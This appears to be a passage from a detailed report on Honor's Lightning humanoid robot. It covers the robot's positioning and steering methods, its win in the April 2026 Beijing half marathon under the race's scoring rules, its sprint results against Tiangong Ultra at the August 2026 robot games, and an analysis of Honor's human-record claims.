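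The satellite positioning came from another Chinese supplier, CHC Navigation, according to a photo caption in the company's *Precision at Every Step* (2026) that lists its StellaX chip and PointX correction service. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, partly because the atmosphere delays the signals. A fixed station whose exact location is known can measure these errors and broadcast corrections to nearby receivers. This technique is called real-time kinematic positioning (RTK), and it reduces the error to a few centimetres. CHC Navigation says it has more than 10,000 such stations.

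Another company, Qianxun, provided the positioning reference for the race. Qianxun's *From Remote Control to Full Autonomy* (2026) says that more than two-thirds of the autonomous teams used its navigation kit, but does not name Honor as a customer. This is compatible with CHC Navigation's claim. About 40% of the 112 teams, or roughly 45, ran autonomously, so up to 15 used something else. Honor's ten teams could be among them.

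Qianxun also put a tracking badge on the shoulder of each of the 300 or more robots to send its position, speed, distance and time to the organisers. Lightning's badge should have recorded how the robot's pace varied. That data would settle several guesses about its speed, but Qianxun's account doesn't include such data for any robot.

Lightning almost certainly also has an inertial measurement unit (IMU), because a running robot can hardly balance without one. An IMU measures acceleration and rotation many times a second. CHC Navigation sells one but does not claim that Lightning used it. It is unclear whether Lightning had cameras. Gasgoo mentions Orbbec depth cameras only for Yuanqizai, the humanoid that Honor was to show at MWC.

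These sensors have different weaknesses. A satellite receiver might report a position ten times a second, so Lightning would travel 70 cm between reports. Trees or tall buildings can also block or reflect the signals. An IMU fills in the gaps, but its small errors add up to a large one within seconds or minutes. A lidar works without satellites, but along a straight, uniform fence it can measure the robot's distance from the fence much better than how far the robot has moved along it.

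Sensor fusion means combining the sensors so that they compensate for each other's weaknesses. CHC Navigation mentions the extended Kalman filter as a common method. The filter predicts the robot's new position from its last position and measured movement. When a satellite reading arrives, the filter moves the prediction towards the reading by an amount that depends on how uncertain each is.

If the prediction is uncertain by 10 cm and the corrected satellite position by 2 cm, the filter moves its estimate 96% of the way from the prediction to the satellite position. If buildings block the corrections and the satellite uncertainty grows to 3 metres, the filter moves its estimate only about 0.1% of the way. It then relies on the IMU and the lidar until the signal improves. A different method, factor graph optimisation, recalculates a series of recent positions together, so a later reading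 can correct an earlier mistake. Honor has not said which method Lightning uses.

Lightning needs an accurate heading as well as an accurate position. At its speed, an uncorrected heading error of 1 degree moves the robot 12 cm sideways every second. Qianxun says its terminal on Linglong, another robot in the race, measures heading to within 0.1 degree when the antennas are one metre apart. A humanoid's shoulders are narrower than that, and moving the antennas closer together makes the heading less accurate.

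### Following the course and avoiding obstacles

The simplest way to steer a robot along a known course is to store the course as a line of coordinates. With a point every metre, the half marathon needs only about 21,000 points. A robot with centimetre-level positioning can follow this line without recognising anything around it.

A fuller method adds a three-dimensional map. Lenovo's *SLAM Navigation Services*, a manual for another robot, describes a typical system. An operator supplies a stored map made of laser points, a flat map for planning and a list of destinations. One module finds the robot's position using the lidar and IMU, a second plans a path, and a third turns the path into movement commands. A robot like this finds its position by shifting and rotating its latest laser scan until it lines up with the stored map.

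Running fast makes this harder. If a lidar scan takes a tenth of a second, Lightning moves 70 cm and its body rocks during the scan. The software has to correct each laser point for the robot's movement, or straight walls will look bent. Inami and colleagues had a similar problem with their camera, and stabilised its images against the body's motion.

Once the robot has calculated its position, it can steer by aiming at a point ahead on its planned line. Suppose Lightning is 30 cm to the side of the line, pointing parallel to it, and aims 7 metres ahead. To reach that point, it has to follow a gentle curve with a radius of about 80 metres, turning at 5 degrees a second. Aiming at a closer point would bring it back to the line sooner, but the sharper turns could upset its balance.

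Bends limit speed as well. On a curve with a radius of 20 metres, a robot running at 7 m/s needs a sideways push from the ground equal to a quarter of its weight, and has to lean inwards by about 14 degrees. On a wet or dusty road, its feet might slip. The steering software has to account for the bend early enough to slow the robot or prepare the lean, which is easy with a stored course.

Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) says the route from Kechuang 17th Street to Nanhaizi Park included more than ten types of terrain. Steering software can slow the robot before a difficult section if that section is in the course data. A learned policy can react to small bumps and slopes using joint and IMU readings, without a view of the ground.

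Not everything on the course could be planned for in advance, because other robots and support crews move, and a barrier may not stand exactly where it did during a rehearsal. A lidar can detect such an obstacle, and the robot then has to go around it or stop. If Lightning slowed by 3 m/s every second and took 0.2 seconds to react, it would need almost 10 metres to stop from race speed.

Olkin and colleagues showed a G1 avoiding obstacles as it ran outdoors, but that robot's top speed was less than half of Lightning's average. Honor has not described how Lightning responds to obstacles. The winning robot hit a barricade near the finish and fell, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026). The collision alone is not enough to tell whether the position estimate, the planned path or the running controller was at fault.

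### What "autonomous" meant in this race

The race's autonomous category was for robots that navigated without human input. Another Lightning finished faster under remote control, but the scoring rule penalised remote-controlled entries. IT168's preview of the August robot games (2026) describes Lightning as fully autonomous and says its system makes every movement decision in real time. "Autonomous" here refers only to steering and running, since people could still prepare the route data, change the battery and lift a fallen robot.

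Fern called what the robots did "specialized autonomy" and compared them with the first autonomous cars, which could follow a lane without help from the driver. He said it would have been scientifically interesting to put a robot in a place it had never seen and have it cross a crowded market without hitting anyone.

Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT and co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, called the race "a stupid publicity stunt". He objected that the robots could not interact with the world because the course was "all premapped", whereas human runners don't know where the track is. He also said that people who watch a robot do one thing well wrongly assume it has a person's general abilities.

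Good evidence indicates that the teams could prepare for the course. Beijing Municipal Government's *Race to Start This Weekend!* (2026) describes a full rehearsal on the night of 11 April, a week before the race, in which more than 70 teams tested route navigation, scheduling and emergency response. Honor has not said what kind of map Lightning used, but the reported satellite equipment would be of little use for steering without at least a stored path to follow.

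Brooks is less convincing about human runners. They follow barriers, signs and other people, and elite runners often study a course beforehand. The important difference is that a person could still finish if the organisers moved part of the route that morning, while nobody has publicly shown that Lightning could. Brooks is more convincing about safety, because the robots had their own lane, and running fast in an empty lane is little evidence of how a robot would run among people.

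A robot can also race autonomously without a stored map. Inami and colleagues' G1 found its lane with a camera at a venue that was new to it, though it depended on clear lane markings.

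## The race of 19 April 2026 and what it showed

The second humanoid half marathon in Beijing E-Town was in effect a time trial. According to the Beijing Municipal Government, the organisers released one robot every 30 seconds and ranked the robots mainly by net time, measured from when a robot crossed the start line to when it crossed the finish line. Each robot carried a radio chip for the timing mats along the route. A judge followed each robot in a golf cart and recorded rule violations, battery changes and penalties.

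At that interval, starting 112 robots would take 55 and a half minutes. If every team sent one robot to the start, the fastest finished before the last ones set off. The starting order also mattered, because a fast robot near the front had an almost empty road. A remote-controlled Lightning started first, according to CGTN (2026). Honor has not said when the winner started or how many robots it overtook.

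### The course and the rules

Sun (2025), in *2026北京亦庄人形机器人半程马拉松将实现人机共跑*, reported from the organisers' December briefing that the route would combine main city roads, a park and a stretch that also hosts international car races. Li (2026), who covered the race for the news site Huanqiu, mentions slopes, sharp bends, manhole covers and changes between hard and soft ground. Soft ground absorbs part of each push, and a foot can slip on a smooth steel cover. The accounts do not give gradients or the length of each surface, so it is hard to say how much of the 21 km was ordinary road.

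About 12,000 people ran the same route that morning in a separate lane. The plan was to put barriers or planted strips between them and the robots, according to Beijing Municipal Government (2025).

The rulebook does not seem to be online, according to Gizmodo's *This Goofy Humanoid Robot Can Run a Half Marathon Faster Than You*, but officials explained the main rules to reporters. The rules were much stricter than in 2025. Operators of remote-controlled robots had to stay in a vehicle unless they had a pressing reason to get out, so they could no longer steer a robot with a joystick while jogging beside it. Teams in the autonomous category could step in only in four situations, which Li does not list. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) reports that the robots had 3 hours 40 minutes to finish, which required an average speed of 5.8 km/h,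 a brisk walking pace.

*Stricter race rules planned for second robot half-marathon* (Yang, 2025) reports that Liang Liang, a deputy director of E-Town's administrative committee, also promised stiffer penalties for changing batteries on the course and for replacing a robot. He wanted to discourage quick fixes and push teams to build durable robots. Replacement had been a loophole because a team that brought in a fresh robot halfway showed only that each machine could last half the distance.

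The officials did not state the size of these penalties in their published remarks. A robot's score should be its net time plus penalties. Lightning reportedly changed its battery once, yet its official result, 50:26, is the same as the net time CGTN gives for the winner. The first change may have carried no penalty, the published result may leave the penalty out, or the battery report may describe a different Lightning robot.

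The rules also allowed one entity to enter at most three teams with the same robot model, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026). Xinhua's photo captions nevertheless name five teams with Lightnings and five with Unitree's H1. Three of the H1 teams have names beginning with "Hang", one with "Bei" and one with "Shang", which could stand for separate entities in Hangzhou, Beijing and Shanghai. Honor may likewise have entered its robots through more than one company.

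### Why the fastest robot did not win

The organisers put autonomous and remote-controlled robots in a single ranking, using two formulas that Sun gives:

autonomous score = net time + penalties

remote-controlled score = 1.2 × net time + penalties

The first Lightning to finish took 48 minutes 19 seconds, but a person was steering it, so its time was multiplied by 1.2, giving 57 minutes 59 seconds before any penalties. Team Qitian Dasheng's autonomous Lightning won with an unadjusted time of 50 minutes 26 seconds. PBS reports that the state broadcaster CCTV put the next two at about 51 and 53 minutes, and their team names appear in Xinhua's captions.

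| Robot and team | Steering | Net time | Score before penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning, Qitian Dasheng (1st) | autonomous | 50:26 | 50:26 |
| Lightning, Leiting Shandian (2nd) | autonomous | about 51 min | about 51 min |
| Lightning, Xinghuo Liaoyuan (3rd) | autonomous | about 53 min | about 53 min |
| Lightning, first across the line | remote-controlled | 48:19 | 57:59 |
| Tiangong Ultra | autonomous | about 75 min | about 75 min |

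Honor says its robots took the top six places. The times in the table fit that claim, since the remote-controlled Lightning scored about 17 minutes better than Tiangong Ultra even with the multiplier. However, the table does not show which robots came fifth and sixth.

To win, the remote-controlled Lightning would have needed a net time under 42 minutes 2 seconds. Liang said the organisers chose the coefficient of 1.2 to encourage research on autonomous navigation, so it doesn't measure how much a human driver helps. The remote-controlled Lightning took only about 4% less time than the autonomous winner. This suggests that autonomous steering slowed Lightning only slightly on this course, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one pair of robots, and Honor may have given them different target speeds.

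Three autonomous Lightnings finished within about three minutes of each other, which is better evidence that the design is sound than a single fast run would be. According to Xinhua's captions, two remote-controlled Lightnings, from the teams Jueying Chitu and Pofeng Shandian, also finished, bringing the total to at least five. Honor has not said how many started, so outsiders cannot work out how often Lightning fails.

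### The crash near the finish

On the final straight, one Lightning veered to the side, hit the advertising boards, spun through the air and landed in a heap. Several handlers in vests ran to it, one carrying a stretcher. The robot did not get up by itself, which some smaller humanoids can do. After the handlers lifted it onto its feet, it ran in place for a while, according to Gizmodo, and then finished the race.

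The Lightning that hit the barrier was probably not the winner, although news reports disagree. The Next Web describes the collision as though it happened to the autonomous winner, and Scientific American can easily be read the same way. Gizmodo states that the robot in the video was the remote-controlled one that finished in 48:19, and that the video's caption is wrong. It does not explain how it identified the robot, but it is the only one of these accounts to address the confusion directly. The Associated Press report carried by PBS also lists the barrier collision among the mishaps of other robots.

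Because a person was steering, the crash is not evidence against Lightning's navigation software. Honor has not said what caused it. The operator may have made a mistake, a command may have arrived late, or something in the robot may have failed. At 7 m/s, a robot travels another 3.5 metres on its old path if a steering command arrives half a second late.

The race was due to start at 7:30 a.m., and this robot set off first, so it probably crashed shortly before 8:18. Its clock kept running while it lay on the ground, so its time of 48:19 includes the delay. No published account gives the length of the delay. Even without it, the robot almost certainly would not have won, because it would have had to finish more than six minutes sooner.

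### How many robots finished

Other robots had more trouble. One fell flat at the start line. Xinhua photographed a Tiangong 1.0 Ultra falling and a robot called GRH150-001 being carried on its support vehicle. Teams still changed batteries despite the stiffer penalties. Xinhua photographed engineers doing so on two versions of Tiangong Ultra and on Honor's own Yuanqizai.

Some reports measure the size of the field in teams and others in robots. When registration closed on 10 March, more than 100 teams had applied, with 26 brands and over 300 robots. The Next Web reports 112 teams, which makes nearly three robots per team, and many of the extra machines were probably spares. Caixin's digest gives just over 100 robots, apparently counting one for each team. Liu and Hu report about 300 robots but call the event five times larger than the year before. That fits the rise in teams from 21 to 112,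 whereas 300 robots would be a fourteenfold increase.

The share of autonomous entries is easier to reconcile. The organisers' figure of 38% is the share of registered teams with autonomous robots, about 43 of 112, and the "about 40%" in race-day reports is probably the same number rounded. Caixin's digest says that about 40% finished autonomously, which is almost certainly a garbled version of that figure, because it would mean that nearly every robot that finished was autonomous.

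Liu and Hu put the completion rate at just over 45%, up from around 30% in 2025. The 2025 figure matches six finishers out of 20 or 21 teams, so the 2026 figure most likely counts teams too, which would mean about 50 teams finished. If it counts every robot instead, about 135 robots finished.

More than half the field therefore failed to finish. The Next Web's remark that failures were "exceptions rather than the norm" is true of the front of the race but not of the rest. The percentages also overstate the improvement on 2025, when the field was so small that three more finishers would have raised the rate to 43%. The 2026 field also included many newcomers, with ten times as many universities as before. According to Li, Zhishen Technology developed its humanoid in little more than two months, using 12 joint motors from its four-legged robots. The typical robot had become somewhat more reliable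 in a year, and the winner was more than three times as fast as the 2025 winner.

### The comparison with Kiplimo

Lightning's time of 50:26 was 6 minutes 54 seconds faster than Jacob Kiplimo's record of 57:20. TechNode's *Honor's humanoid robot breaks human half marathon record in 50min 26sec* (2026) compares it with a record of 56:42 instead. Kiplimo ran that time in Barcelona in February 2025, but World Athletics, the sport's governing body, did not accept it as a record, reportedly because a car had driven too close in front of him.

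Zhao Haijie won the men's event in the human race, held on the same route the same morning, in 1 hour 7 minutes 47 seconds, more than 17 minutes slower than Lightning. Comparing their times avoids most of the difference in course and weather, but Zhao was also more than ten minutes slower than Kiplimo, so his time is a poor measure of the limits of human running.

The robots ran under much more lenient rules than Kiplimo did. They could change batteries during the race, while a runner relies mostly on energy already stored in the body. When Lightning fell, a crew stood it back up and its time still counted. A runner who gets that kind of help in a road race risks disqualification.

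These advantages do not explain a gap of nearly seven minutes. Even if the battery change had added a full minute to Lightning's time, that would be only about a seventh of the margin. A heavier battery that needed no change might have slowed the robot, but it had a lot of time to spare.

A two-legged machine, with a crew close by, has covered a half marathon on roads faster than any person. It holds no athletics record, because World Athletics reserves its records for people. Rodney Brooks compared the event to the old races between horses and cars and said the result "doesn't matter". Wheeled machines have outrun people for well over a century, so a machine winning is no surprise, but doing it on legs was new.

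### What the race was worth

The chip times show how fast the robots ran. Three Lightnings finished on the podium, which shows that the design can last 21 km while steering itself. Much of the argument afterwards concerned questions that a race in a fenced lane could not test.

Brooks objected that the robots knew the course in advance, and the organisers had indeed announced that each team would get a personal "butler" whose services included mapping the route. He also asked how many people and vehicles had supported each robot. Every robot had at least a judge's golf cart behind it, and every remote-controlled one had an operator in a vehicle. Honor has not published the size of its crews.

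His main complaint was that the race "shows no safety at all". He said it would be amazing if a robot ran safely in a crowd. The organisers had good reason not to try it, because a 50 kg robot running at 7 m/s has as much energy as the same robot falling 2.5 metres. The barriers made the event safer for the runners, but because of them the race provided no evidence about how Lightning behaves around people.

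Brooks called the race a publicity stunt. Publicity was surely a large part of what Honor wanted, though that does not make its robot's time less accurate. The first race had drawn about 128 million online viewers, according to China Daily. The winner's official reward was a promise of industrial orders worth more than 1 million yuan, which is tiny compared with Honor's $10 billion AI plan.

Alan Fern attributed the improvement to "good old-fashioned engineering and investment". He said the 2025 robots were slower and many broke, while the new ones were fast and did not break down, but he saw no scientific advance in how they ran. Shang Yangxing of BridgeDP Robotics also credited hardware engineering and spending. Their agreement is some evidence, since an American academic and the head of a Chinese robotics supplier have quite different interests, but both were judging from outside. The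 race showed that Honor's engineering worked, but outsiders can't tell whether any of the science behind it was new without seeing the company's unpublished methods.

Both men want to see robots cope with unfamiliar places. Shang said the field should now focus on robots that work in varied environments, according to Caixin's digest. One machine at the finish area came fairly close to the crowded-market test Fern had suggested. Li reports that a robot guide dog from Amap, Alibaba's mapping service, led a visually impaired man around moving obstacles and through a dense crowd to a refreshment stand, without a preset route. Amap was demonstrating its own product, and a guide dog moves at walking pace, but this was a harder test of navigation than anything the humanoids did in their lane.

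Jonathan Hurst was more generous. He saw the race as a turning point in worldwide interest in robotics, and thought the field was reaching the scale at which the hard work can properly begin. His own company, Agility Robotics, has spent much of the past two years getting its humanoid, Digit, to work safely in a warehouse. He sees complaining that the racing robots can't do that yet as like complaining that the first cars couldn't fly.

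The fivefold growth in teams supports Hurst's point about scale, though the city encouraged that growth with free workspace, shared robots and cheap computing power. Hurst also co-founded a company that makes humanoids, and so benefits from wider interest in them.

Yanran Ding told Scientific American that after the race, hardware was no longer the limit and researchers could concentrate on algorithms. He said people wrongly assume that outrunning a human is harder for a robot than folding laundry. His view of the hardware fits the Lightnings better than the whole field, since more than half the teams could not get a robot to the finish.

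Honor answers the charge that racing is useless by saying that it tests parts for later use. Du Xiaodi said the robot's structural reliability and liquid cooling could be useful in industry. A test engineer at Honor, possibly Du himself, told Liu and Hu that car racing had driven technical progress in the same way. Jaguar, for example, won at Le Mans in 1953 with disc brakes, which later became standard on ordinary cars. But many other racing parts never reach ordinary cars because they are too expensive or wear out too soon.

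Long test runs can expose weak parts, as they did during Lightning's development, when a knee broke after 10 km. But a factory robot that works 2,000 hours a year runs for as long as 2,400 of Lightning's half marathons, usually at lower power and with its arms doing much of the work. Fifty minutes at high power is a good test of whether a cooling system can remove enough heat, but a poor test of whether the hoses, seals and gears will last for years. Honor could provide better evidence of durability by running the joints on a test bench and publishing how many hours they last.

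## August 2026: the sprint version

Four months after the half marathon, Honor took a modified Lightning to the second World Humanoid Robot Games, held from 22 to 26 August 2026 at Beijing's National Speed Skating Oval. The games drew 666 teams and 2,056 robots from 16 countries, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026). Lightning raced over 100, 400 and 1,500 metres and beat the human world record at each distance, but it lost all three finals to Tiangong Ultra, the model that had finished about 25 minutes behind it in April.

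### What Honor changed

Before the games, Gao Shiming of Honor's incubation department told state television that his team had lengthened the new version's effective leg from 0.95 m to 1.05 m and changed the proportions of thigh and shin, IT之家 reported. He said the team had also made the structure lighter and given the joint modules more torque and a faster response. The report gives no figures for the weight or the new torque.

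The longer leg made the lighter structure more important. Stretching a leg by 10.5% without changing its mass raises its moment of inertia about the hip by 22%, so the hip motor needs 22% more torque to swing it at the same rate. Honor's description suggests the company used topology optimisation, in which software removes material from the areas of a part that carry little load.

Some reports of Honor's announcement on 23 August still gave the leg length as 0.95 m. 快科技's report gives that figure in a background paragraph about the robot from Qitian Dasheng, the team that won in April. *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record* (Majumdar, 2026) lists 0.95 m legs for the half marathon robot and 1.05 m legs for the one at the games. The sprint version's height is unknown, but it would be 179 cm instead of 169 cm if Honor changed only the legs.

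None of these accounts mentions new feet, a new pump or a new radiator. Yang writes that the team looked for the best balance between top speed and heat, which could mean better cooling or a well-chosen pace.

Lightning's steering changed for the sprints. Satellite positioning works poorly under a roof, so the equipment suppliers described in April would have been of little use. Over 100 metres, Lightning steered by cameras alone, and Honor added some at the hips because the hips sway least during a run. For the 400 metres, it also had a "radar" on its head, a word Chinese writers often use for lidar. At 14.5 m/s, a 1-degree heading error moves a robot 25 cm sideways every second, and a standard running lane is only 1.22 m wide.

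The robots ran autonomously. An operator gave one command at the start and could not intervene after that, according to *从“害羞狂奔”到1500米耐力赛，机器人一天多次刷新人类纪录* (刘, 2026). Beijing Youth Daily's *“天工”机器人为何能屡破赛事纪录* (2026) makes clear that the exceptions were the 100-metre and 400-metre obstacle races, although IT之家's wording could suggest that the rule exempted the flat 100 metres.

### The results

Reuters' *Chinese humanoid robot Lightning beats human 100m world record* (2026) reports that Lightning set its best-known sprint time, 9.32 seconds, and its peak speed, 14.5 m/s, in a preparatory test rather than a race. The table lists the test first, then the races in order.

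| Date | Event | Lightning | Tiangong Ultra | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the games | 100 m test | 9.32 s | – | 9.58 s |
| 22 August | 100 m, opening night | 9.47 s | 9.39 s | 9.58 s |
| 22 August | 400 m heats | 40.6 s | 39.70 s | 43.03 s |
| 23 August | 400 m final | 39.45 s (2nd) | 38.15 s (1st) | 43.03 s |
| 23 August | 1,500 m final | 2:30.22 (3rd) | 2:21.63 (1st) | 3:26.00 |
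| 25 August | 100 m, second round | 8.94 s | 8.86 s | 9.58 s |
| 26 August | 100 m final | 8.83 s (3rd) | 8.64 s (1st) | 9.58 s |

"Lightning" here means the model, because different teams ran different units. In the 400-metre final, three Lightnings finished behind Tiangong Ultra in 39.45, 39.66 and 40.08 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). As in April, several units performed almost equally well. The fastest Lightning in the 400 metres belonged to the team Zhuifeng Zaizai, and Fenghuo Shandian's ran the 1,500 metres in 2:30.22, according to 每经网's *2分21秒63 天卓队夺得人形机器人1500米冠军* (2026).

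A Tiangong Ultra won the 100-metre final in 8.64 seconds, as Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) reports, and another took silver. The Associated Press first gave the winning time as 8.84 seconds and then corrected it, according to humanoid.guide's *Tiangong Ultra lowers 100 meter record again to 8.64 seconds*. The uncorrected time would wrongly make Honor the winner, because Lightning's time was 8.83 seconds.

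Lightning's 8.83-second run almost certainly won bronze. 凤凰网科技's *荣耀机器人闪电百米大战跑出8秒83，刷新可靠性上限* (2026) reports the time without a placing, and 新华网's *8秒64，机器人“百米飞人赛”实现突破* (2026) names Fenghuo Shandian as the bronze medallist without a time, but Honor counts that team's 1,500-metre time as Lightning's.

Lightning led the 100 metres on opening night until near the finish, according to humanoid.guide's *Tiangong Ultra clocks 9.39 seconds in 100 metre sprint*. Guo Yijie, who leads Tiangong Ultra's development, told Global Times that his robot started more slowly but had a higher top speed. In a Reuters interview with Baptista, he blamed the slow start on its heavier legs and said it could keep accelerating beyond about 10 m/s.

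Between opening night and the final, Tiangong Ultra improved by 0.75 seconds and Lightning by 0.64. Guo's team used a different learned running program in each round, and by the second round had cut the robot's reaction time at the start by about half a second. Honor has not explained Lightning's improvement, but four days is too short to design and make new legs, so most of it probably came from software too.

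### What ten more centimetres can explain

If the step rate and swing angle stay the same and the distance covered in the air grows in proportion, a 10.5% longer leg makes each step 10.5% longer. That would raise Lightning's average half-marathon speed from 6.97 m/s to 7.70 m/s.

Lightning peaked at 14.5 m/s in the sprint test, 2.08 times its half-marathon average. At four steps a second, its longer legs would lengthen each step from 1.74 m to 1.93 m, but the robot would still have to go 1.88 times as fast to reach the peak. It would need 7.5 steps a second at that length, or steps of 2.9 m at five a second.

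Unitree's "Superman" reportedly peaked at 12.66 m/s, or 14.9 leg lengths a second, compared with 13.8 for the sprinting Lightning. Superman, which has shorter legs, was therefore faster for its size.

Much of the difference in speed between April and August comes from the shorter distance rather than the redesign. A half marathon's average speed includes every bend and any stop, and the robot has to protect its motors for 50 minutes. The April version could surely exceed 7 m/s for a few seconds, but Honor has not published that version's top speed, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from the new hardware.

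### How a sprint loads the robot

Unlike a marathon robot, which holds a steady speed after the start, a sprinting robot spends a large part of the race accelerating. If Lightning gained speed evenly in the test, reached 14.5 m/s and held it to the line, it must have accelerated at about 3 m/s² for 4.8 seconds, over the first 35 metres. If we again assume that it weighs 50 kg, forward motion alone would have taken about 2.2 kilowatts at the end of that phase.

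If the leg sweeps through 60 degrees while the foot is on the ground, as in the half-marathon estimate, a 1.05 m leg carries the body 1.05 m during each contact. At top speed this takes 0.072 seconds, compared with 0.136 seconds in April. The hip has to turn at about 138 revolutions a minute instead of 73, so a motor that loses torque at high speed may not keep up even if its peak torque is ample.

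The shorter contact also requires a harder push. At five steps a second, the average force during contact would be 2.8 times the robot's weight and the peak about 4.1 times. With the knee bent 50 degrees, a 50 kg robot would need about 450 N·m at the knee. That exceeds the 400 N·m Honor quoted for the April module, which may be why Honor raised the torque. Quicker steps or straighter legs would reduce the torque needed.

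Heat matters less in a sprint because it has less time to build up. If each main leg motor gave off 1 kilowatt of heat, more than three times the half-marathon guess, and had 2 kg of metal to warm, then without cooling it would heat up by 10 °C during Lightning's 100-metre final, 46 °C during the 400 metres and 175 °C during the 1,500 metres. These are averages, and the windings would heat up more because they warm faster than the steel around them. Even so, a robot could run the 100 metres without liquid cooling, but it would need it to work this hard for 1,500 metres.

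Sprinting changes the demands on the battery in a similar way. If it doubles the cost of transport assumed for the half marathon, from 0.5 to 1, running 100 metres takes only 14 watt-hours, less than an ordinary phone battery holds. But the robot draws that energy in under nine seconds, at an average of about 5.6 kilowatts, with higher peaks during each push. In Beijing News' *机器人中短跑一年内全面超越人类* (2026), Guo said that Tiangong Ultra's power supply must likewise be able to discharge at very high power, and that its circuit boards must be more reliable.

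According to 刘, Honor's team likewise said that the 100 metres tests explosive power, the 400 metres combines speed with heat removal, and the 1,500 metres adds pacing, bends and endurance. A robot running at 10 m/s has to lean inwards by about 16 degrees on the bends of a standard track, which have an inside radius of about 36.5 metres. Han Gang, a motion-control specialist on the Tiangong team, told 刘 that a robot may hold its lean on the first lap but lose stability by the third or fourth as its joints heat up.

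Lightning averaged 10.0 m/s over 1,500 metres, nearly matching its 10.1 m/s over 400. The human record holders' averages fall from 9.3 m/s to 7.3 m/s between those distances. A motor can repeat the same push until it overheats or the battery runs down, whereas a runner's muscles tire within the first minute. Lightning's time was about 8% below the human record over 100 and 400 metres, 12% below it in the half marathon and 27% below it over 1,500 metres. Of these four distances, 1,500 metres seems to suit a robot best, because it is long enough to tire a runner but short enough for the motors to run hard throughout.

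A race of two and a half minutes is also too short to show whether Tiangong Ultra had caught up over 21 km, because a robot can win it with cooling that would fail in a 50-minute race. X-Humanoid had upgraded Tiangong Ultra's motors, shape and cooling, according to 刘, and by August the robot was faster than Lightning at every distance the two raced.

### Hitting the barrier

Stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Braking at 3 m/s², a robot needs about 8 metres to stop from 7 m/s and 35 metres from 14.5 m/s. To stop from 14.5 m/s within 10 metres, it would have to brake at 10.5 m/s², so its feet would need to push forwards on the ground with a force greater than its weight. Few soles grip that well, and the robot would also have to lean far back to avoid pitching over.

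In the 100-metre final, several robots, including the winner, ran into a padded barrier that the organisers had put a short distance beyond the finish. Sparks flew, staff used fire extinguishers, and almost all the runners left on stretchers, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). Guo told Baptista that braking was a major challenge for Tiangong Ultra, which weighs 75 kg and can exceed 17 m/s. He said future versions could be lighter, brake harder and adopt a safer posture.

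Lightning also hit the barrier at least once. Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* reports that both robots that beat Usain Bolt's time on opening night crashed into the padded wall, and the one that ran 9.47 seconds was Lightning. Le Fil Robotique's *Le robot humanoïde « Lightning » d'Honor court le 400 m* (2026) says Elon Musk shared footage and remarked on how well the robot withstood a full-speed collision with a barrier. The article is an AI-generated summary of another outlet's story and does not date the collision, so it may describe the same crash.

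If a 50 kg robot hits padding at 10 m/s and stops within half a metre, the average force is about ten times its weight. Li Zheng gave the same multiple for the shock at the knee during running, but a crash can load the head, arms and shell in directions they weren't designed for. Surviving the crash suggests that the frame is strong, but it doesn't show that the gears, hoses and battery escaped damage, and Honor has published no inspection. It also doesn't show that the robot could stop on its own, because the wall stopped it.

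The final provides better evidence of braking. 凤凰网科技 reports that Lightning stood steadily after finishing, in an article that also promotes Honor's phones. A 新华网 photo caption partly supports this, describing Fenghuo Shandian's robot greeting the crowd after the race. Lightning was probably the exception to AP's "almost all". Its lower top speed would have helped, since a 50 kg robot at 14.5 m/s has about half the kinetic energy of a 75 kg robot at 17 m/s.

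### The claim of five human records

On the evening of 23 August, Honor announced that Lightning had broken five human world records, IT之家 reported that night. The five marks were 50:26 for the half marathon, 2:30 for 1,500 metres, 39.45 seconds for 400 metres, 9.32 seconds for 100 metres, and a peak speed of 14.5 m/s.

The first three are race results. The other two come from the preparatory test, and no published account explains how Honor timed the run or measured the peak. Liu (2026), in *Robot developed by Shenzhen-based Honor breaks men's 400m world record*, reports that the 100-metre mark came in training. Lightning had already beaten Bolt's time in a race the night before the announcement, running 9.47 seconds, but Honor chose to announce the faster test time.

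Athletics has no official record for peak speed. Bolt reached about 12.3 m/s in his record race, so 14.5 m/s is well above his peak if the measurement is sound. However, a runner's speed varies within every step, so a peak measured over a hundredth of a second will be higher than one averaged over several steps.

Lightning broke the other four records only in the sense that it covered the distance in less time. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* applies the same caveat to all the robots' results at the games. Lightning also wasn't the fastest robot on the track. By the time of Honor's announcement, Tiangong Ultra had won the 400-metre and 1,500-metre finals and had run a 100-metre heat in 9.32 seconds, the same time Lightning had run in a test.

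The final on 26 August strengthened the weakest part of the claim, the 100-metre time, which TechWeb was reporting as 8.83 seconds by 1 September. Race results now support the claim at all four distances, and only the peak speed still relies on the test.

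## What Honor says it will do with robots

By early December 2026, Honor had shown its humanoids in Europe, the Middle East and much of Asia, but it had published no price or sale date for either. Most of its statements about robots describe plans. The only product it has launched under the robot label is a phone with a moving camera. The table lists the main statements and appearances of 2026 by date.

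| Date | Speaker | Statement or event | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Honor, press release | Robots for shops, workplace inspections and companionship | plan, with a stage demonstration |
| 20 April | Honor, speaker not named | Six-layer embodied AI ecosystem within three to five years | plan |
| 25–28 June | Honor | Yuanqizai as "store manager" in a Hong Kong shop | demonstration |
| 18 July | Li Jian, chief executive | AI to become a humanlike partner, starting with the Robot Phone | plan |
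| 12 August | Li Jian | Robot Phone, from 9,999 yuan | product on sale |
| 12 August | Li Jian | Phones as the first source of growth, robots as part of the second | plan |
| 19 August | Guan Haitao, chief marketing officer | Lightning and Yuanqizai to enter the robot games | demonstration |
| 1 September | Honor, speaker not named | Robot business to focus on consumers | plan |
| 20 September | Honor, speaker not named | Robot technology to spread to consumer devices | plan |
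| 20 October | Honor, speaker not named | WIN2 phones to share Lightning's core technology | plan |
| 22 November | Honor | Both robots at the Milan half marathon | demonstration |

### Yuanqizai as a shop assistant

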